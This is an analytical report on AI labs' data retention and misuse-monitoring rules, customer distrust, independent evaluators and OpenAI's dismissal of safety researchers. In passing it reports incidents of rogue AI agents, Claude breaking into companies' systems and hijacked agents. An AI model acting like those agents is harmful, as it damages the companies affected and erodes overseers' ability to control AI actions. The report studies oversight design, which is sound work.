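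The hardware is expensive, but some companies could afford it. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on four Nvidia B200 GPUs and got 94% of the output that eight produced. If each GPU cost $4 an hour, four would cost about $140,000 a year. Two engineers to maintain them might cost another $400,000. For a company with 200 users, the total would be $2,700 a year per user, most of it for staff. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies that run models themselves are "trading control for responsibility". They would need more machines to cope with breakdowns or heavy use, and their engineers would have to install security updates and test each new model.

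A smaller firm can rent the GPUs instead. The cloud company might then be able to read the firm's data, which brings back a version of the original problem. Confidential computing is more convincing here because the customer chooses the software and can inspect it before checking the attestation. Google Cloud rents out protected machines with GPUs for this purpose. The customer must still trust the hardware and whoever guards the data center, but not an AI lab's secret code.

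Many companies will probably run an open model for routine or sensitive work and use a lab's model for problems the open one can't solve. They need to divide the work carefully. If Halden's software automatically forwards every question its own model can't answer, the lab will receive fewer questions, but they will be the hardest ones, which may reveal the most about what Halden is trying to do.

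## Effects on trust in the labs' safety oversight

Safety reviewers who read customers' prompts to catch attackers also see those customers' unpublished work, and an access log doesn't record what they do with it. A customer would have trouble telling a genuine safety rule from an excuse to collect data, because in either case the provider would keep the same text for the same length of time and give the same assurances.

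If customers decide that safety monitoring is an excuse to see their data, the labs could lose sales. Customers might also refuse monitoring that would have caught real attacks and stop believing the labs' warnings about dangerous models.

### The labs' case

Anthropic bases its argument on abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, which it describes in its *Threat intelligence report* (2026). The company considers AI most dangerous in cyberattacks because it lets attackers work faster, hit more targets and use fewer resources.

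According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, Anthropic has seen some of these attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's systems, staff or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The blogger calls this a standard argument for keeping security records, with or without AI.

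The cases in the threat report all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the 30-day retention rule doesn't cover. These cases are good evidence that misuse happens, but not of how much misuse the rule would catch. Anthropic describes the rule as a "conservative approach" to a more capable class of model, so the rule is partly a precaution against attacks that haven't happened yet.

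When it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitoring logs themselves, Anthropic denied that "a desire to train on enterprise data" had motivated the rule. It said it had never trained on such data without explicit permission and never would. This addresses the most common suspicion, but not the worry that staff might learn from the logs in other ways.

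In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Companies don't usually annoy their best customers on purpose, so the admission is some evidence of sincerity. But Anthropic made it two months after the rule took effect, when the anger was already obvious, and a company that valued the data highly enough might also accept those risks.

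Other facts are more persuasive. Anthropic already stored most businesses' chats, so the rule added only the traffic of customers with ZDR. OpenAI was trying to win those customers and had good reason to call the rule unnecessary, yet it agreed with Anthropic about the technical problem. Anthropic also built EFS and doesn't charge for it. A lab that wanted the text for itself would have had little reason to do that, although pressure from customers and OpenAI may have forced Anthropic to.

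Some customers' security chiefs supported Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable and Mythos from the start. The June 9 announcement quotes Fermin Serna of the data company Databricks, who "strongly" supported it. The security chief of the payments company Stripe praised Anthropic's openness about how it handles data. By September, Stripe welcomed the option to keep the logs in its own cloud account.

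Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said of EFS, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Zach Powers, the security chief of the healthcare AI company Abridge, praised OpenAI for listening to customers, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026).

The people the labs quote understand the technology and are responsible for their companies' secrets, so their views deserve some weight. But the labs chose whom to quote, and some of the companies depend on the labs' models for their own products. Help Net Security points out that the 100 or more customers Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market.

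### The critics' case

A lab could start collecting data for safety and later find another use for it, so the critics' case doesn't depend on Anthropic having lied about its motive. Similarly, Amazon learned its sellers' suppliers and prices through its checks for counterfeit goods.

Customers can't check how a lab uses the data it collects, and they may not know what the lab considers dangerous. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, complained in August 2026 that neither lab had disclosed its criteria for calling something "unsafe" or a "cyberattack". Neither had published an independent audit of its new monitoring system. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. The article argues that cloud companies have clearer rules, because customers expect them to look at data only in response to a warrant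 or similar legal demand. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, is on Amazon's board.

Courts can also override a lab's plans for the data it stores. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never kept their data.

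Anthropic has already loosened its public description of the 30-day rule. The June version of its help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, was stricter than the current version in three ways.

| | June 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | When it is flagged for "potential serious harm", or the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example when it is flagged for "potential harm" |
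| Reviewers' tools | Prevent exporting, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires it to keep |

Anthropic may have changed the description without changing what its reviewers do. But a customer who accepted the rule because of the June wording now has a weaker assurance, and Anthropic didn't need that customer's agreement to change the wording.

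A lab can do this more easily when customers have no good alternative. Palantir and a large American utility both asked Anthropic for a zero data retention (ZDR) promise that it could never withdraw. Anthropic refused the utility, according to *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, 李's Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Anthropic also kept the right to cancel the option that lets customers store their own logs.

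OpenAI's statements about metadata have given critics a different reason for concern. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it uses metadata only "to better understand how our services are used". But 李 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The two statements may refer to different kinds of metadata, but a customer who had read only the first would still be surprised by the second.

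### How customers have reacted

The Information reported in *Anthropic Data Fears* (September 2026) that large companies have started demanding new guarantees from the labs or using their models less. Most of the details below come from 李's account. The report about Microsoft's staff comes from a secondhand source, Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026).

| Company | Reported response | Other interests |
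|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable through its platform and demanded irrevocable ZDR | Sells a platform that promises to protect companies' secrets |
| Nvidia | Uses Fable only for less sensitive work, such as open-source software | Makes its own Nemotron models, which it uses for supply-chain monitoring |
| Microsoft | Told staff not to use Fable 5 for work the day after its launch | Sells rival AI products |
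| Booz Allen Hamilton | Barred Fable from work on its proprietary cybersecurity software | Sells cybersecurity services |
| A large US utility | Dropped a planned test of Fable on core electricity infrastructure | None apparent |
| Northrop Grumman | Runs open models on servers with no internet connection | None apparent |
| Novo Nordisk | Lets Claude handle public and general material but not proprietary data | Develops drugs, as Anthropic now does |

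Several of these companies benefit when others distrust the labs. Palantir gives its customers a guide to negotiating ZDR with AI providers. Microsoft has been trying to win over OpenAI's business customers and offered at least one of them a system that runs entirely on private servers, at a cost of millions of dollars over several years. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, thinks ZDR should be on by default, and Nvidia would probably sell more chips if companies ran their own models.

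The utility is better evidence because it has no AI to sell. It gave up a product it had wanted to test, and it still uses Anthropic's models for finance and human resources, so it doesn't seem to object to the company in general. Northrop Grumman is weaker evidence because it was using isolated servers long before Anthropic changed its rule. Novo Nordisk's ban may also be an ordinary precaution that would apply to any outside supplier.

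The resistance has continued despite the new safeguards. Around the start of December, when EFS was already in public beta, The Information reported that many biotech companies and banks were reluctant to trust the labs. However, that report was about the labs' efforts to obtain data for building better models, and a bank could refuse to supply such data and still be happy to use Claude every day.

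It is hard to tell how common any of this is. In August, Wallstreetcn, which published 李's article, reported survey data showing that Fable 5 had only 11% of enterprise spending two months after its release. The same day, it published another article suggesting that businesses were avoiding the most expensive AI, so price may explain the low figure as well as privacy does.

Semafor reported in July that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had doubled its share of use on OpenRouter in six months. DeepSeek's open models are much cheaper than the American labs' models, so price could explain the shift. Over a similar period, the number of tokens Harvey processed for its legal customers rose 14-fold. Lawyers are among the most secretive customers, and their work on Harvey goes to the big labs' models. None of these figures isolates the effect of the retention rule, but they don't suggest that customers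 are leaving the labs in large numbers.

The evidence suggests that companies still use the labs' models for most work, but that some keep their most sensitive projects away from them. Forlini found that businesses had begun using "sovereign AI", a phrase once applied mainly to governments, to mean controlling their own models and computers.

### Three kinds of trust

A customer can trust a lab's confidentiality, competence or safety judgement without trusting all three. Trusting its confidentiality means believing that it won't misuse what it sees, while trusting its competence means believing that it can control its own systems. Safety judgement includes the lab's view of which models are dangerous and what precautions they need.

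The utility seems to have lost some trust in Anthropic's confidentiality but little else, since it probably wouldn't let a company it considered incompetent handle its finance work. The banks that helped design EFS made a similar distinction. Help Net Security observes that they objected only to Anthropic's staff reviewing suspicious activity, not to the review itself. The banks had accepted Anthropic's judgement about the danger.

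However, distrust can spread in other ways. The incidents involving rogue AI agents were mainly failures of control, but Forlini reports that they made companies more afraid that a model would take or publish their data. Semafor argues that the labs have a credibility problem because they trained their models on the internet's content without asking. Their past conduct towards authors can therefore affect how much a bank trusts their promises today.

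Doubts about confidentiality could also damage trust in a lab's safety judgement, because Anthropic justified its data rule by saying that Fable 5 needed extra monitoring. Anyone who thinks this was a pretext has to doubt that the model needed the monitoring. If Anthropic later warned that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, that person might assume the company wanted more data. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened among large customers. The risk is greater among people who know the dispute only from Karp's accusations of theft.

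### What safety loses when customers leave

Monitoring can make the world less safe if it drives enough customers to models that nobody monitors. Suppose checks on single requests catch a share *d*₁ of serious misuse, and checks across many requests catch a larger share, *d*₂. Customers who leave catch a share *d*₀ on their own. If misuse is equally common among those who stay and those who go, the new monitoring catches more in total only if the share of customers who leave is below

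(*d*₂ − *d*₁) ÷ (*d*₂ − *d*₀)

| Single-request checks catch | Cross-request checks catch | Departing customers catch | Monitoring backfires if more than this share leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 0% | 43% |
| 60% | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 25% |

These numbers are invented, because neither lab has published the real ones. The real figures matter because if the new checks catch only slightly more than the old ones, losing a modest share of customers would cancel the benefit. A customer who moves to another lab that also compares requests would reduce the benefit much less.

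The calculation covers misuse of honest companies' accounts, such as attacks with stolen keys. Deliberate attackers can already download an open-weight model, which its maker can't monitor. According to ai.rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. Even if that overrates GLM, retention at Anthropic can't stop attackers who use open models, though it can still force them to use a weaker model or to spend time and money running their own.

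The type of work that customers move matters as much as the number of customers who move it. Booz Allen removed its cybersecurity software from Fable, and the utility kept Fable away from the power grid. A hijacked agent could do far more damage in either place than in a human resources department. If customers moved this work to an open model that nobody supervised, their distrust would have led them to give up monitoring where it was most needed. But if the utility simply kept its engineers in charge of the grid, no AI agent could misbehave there, and that might be safer.

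The rule was meant to make Fable 5 safe, but it has also reduced independent testing of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions. A lab that had seen the questions could train a model to answer them, so the foundation had the same worry as a business with a trade secret.

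### Who could do the monitoring

Letting customers review their own alerts, as EFS does, addresses the objection that banks and other regulated companies raised. It works well when the customer is the victim. For example, if someone steals a bank employee's password, the bank wants to know, and its investigators can ask the employee about it.

Sending alerts only to the customer works badly if the customer is the culprit. A company using Claude to break into its competitors' systems won't report itself, and a dishonest member of its security team could delete the alert, so a lab that receives nothing has to rely on its customers' honesty. If the lab receives at least the category and severity of each alert, as OpenAI does with Private Safety Processing, it can act against such a customer without reading the text.

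An independent monitor would avoid both problems. A non-profit organisation with no AI products could run the detection software, review the alerts and tell the lab only when it needed to block an account. It could also link the parts of an attack spread across several companies. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, the banking group that helped Anthropic design EFS, shows that competitors can work together on security.

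But an independent monitor would hold secrets from many companies at once, so thieves would have good reason to attack it, and its staff would face the same temptations as a lab's. It would also depend on the labs to explain new kinds of attack. Customers would benefit most if the monitor worked inside their own storage and never collected text centrally.

Another possibility is to put outside evaluators in the labs. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR among the organisations that have tested the company's models. Anthropic also planned a METR review of the incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems. These arrangements mostly concern what models can do. To deal with the conflict of interest, evaluators would also have to examine what the lab's employees do with customers' data.

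For example, an evaluator with a permanent desk at the lab could pick 50 entries from the reviewers' access log each month and check what triggered each review, how much the reviewer read, and where the information went next. If 2% of reviews were improper and the evaluator could recognise them, the evaluator would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. The evaluator would still miss cases where a reviewer remembered an idea and used it later.

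The rules for company auditors could serve as a model for keeping such evaluators independent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. Auditors may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive worked on its audit as an employee of the firm within the past year. Executives may not mislead or coerce the auditors.

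METR had fewer protections than auditors do when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI brought it in and could remove non-public information from its report. Under rules like those for auditors, independent directors would have chosen the evaluator and settled disputes over what it could publish. A ban on selling labs other services would also matter, because an evaluator that earned most of its money from helping labs build tests might hesitate to criticise those labs.

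### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who can talk to them freely. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied any misconduct in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

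Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not described the information or identified the policies.

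Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

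Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI could fairly dismiss them for passing on information it had a legitimate reason to protect, even if they meant well. But if they gave METR only what it needed for an investigation that OpenAI had requested, the company punished them for helping its own evaluator.

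Customers have reasons to sympathise with both sides. A bank wants its provider to be strict with employees who share confidential information, because some of that information may be the bank's. But in the earlier cases at Amazon, much of the best evidence of misuse came from former employees. If OpenAI's staff now think they could lose their jobs for talking to an outsider, customers are less likely to hear about misuse of their data, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is accurate.

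The US Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. METR is neither a government body nor an employee's lawyer, so a researcher who took the same evidence there couldn't rely on this rule.

A lab could fill that gap by agreeing in writing which employees may speak to an evaluator, what they may show it and how the evaluator must protect customers' secrets. It could also require independent directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently helped the evaluator. The directors would see the evidence that OpenAI has kept private, and the lab could still dismiss a researcher who really had mishandled customers' data.
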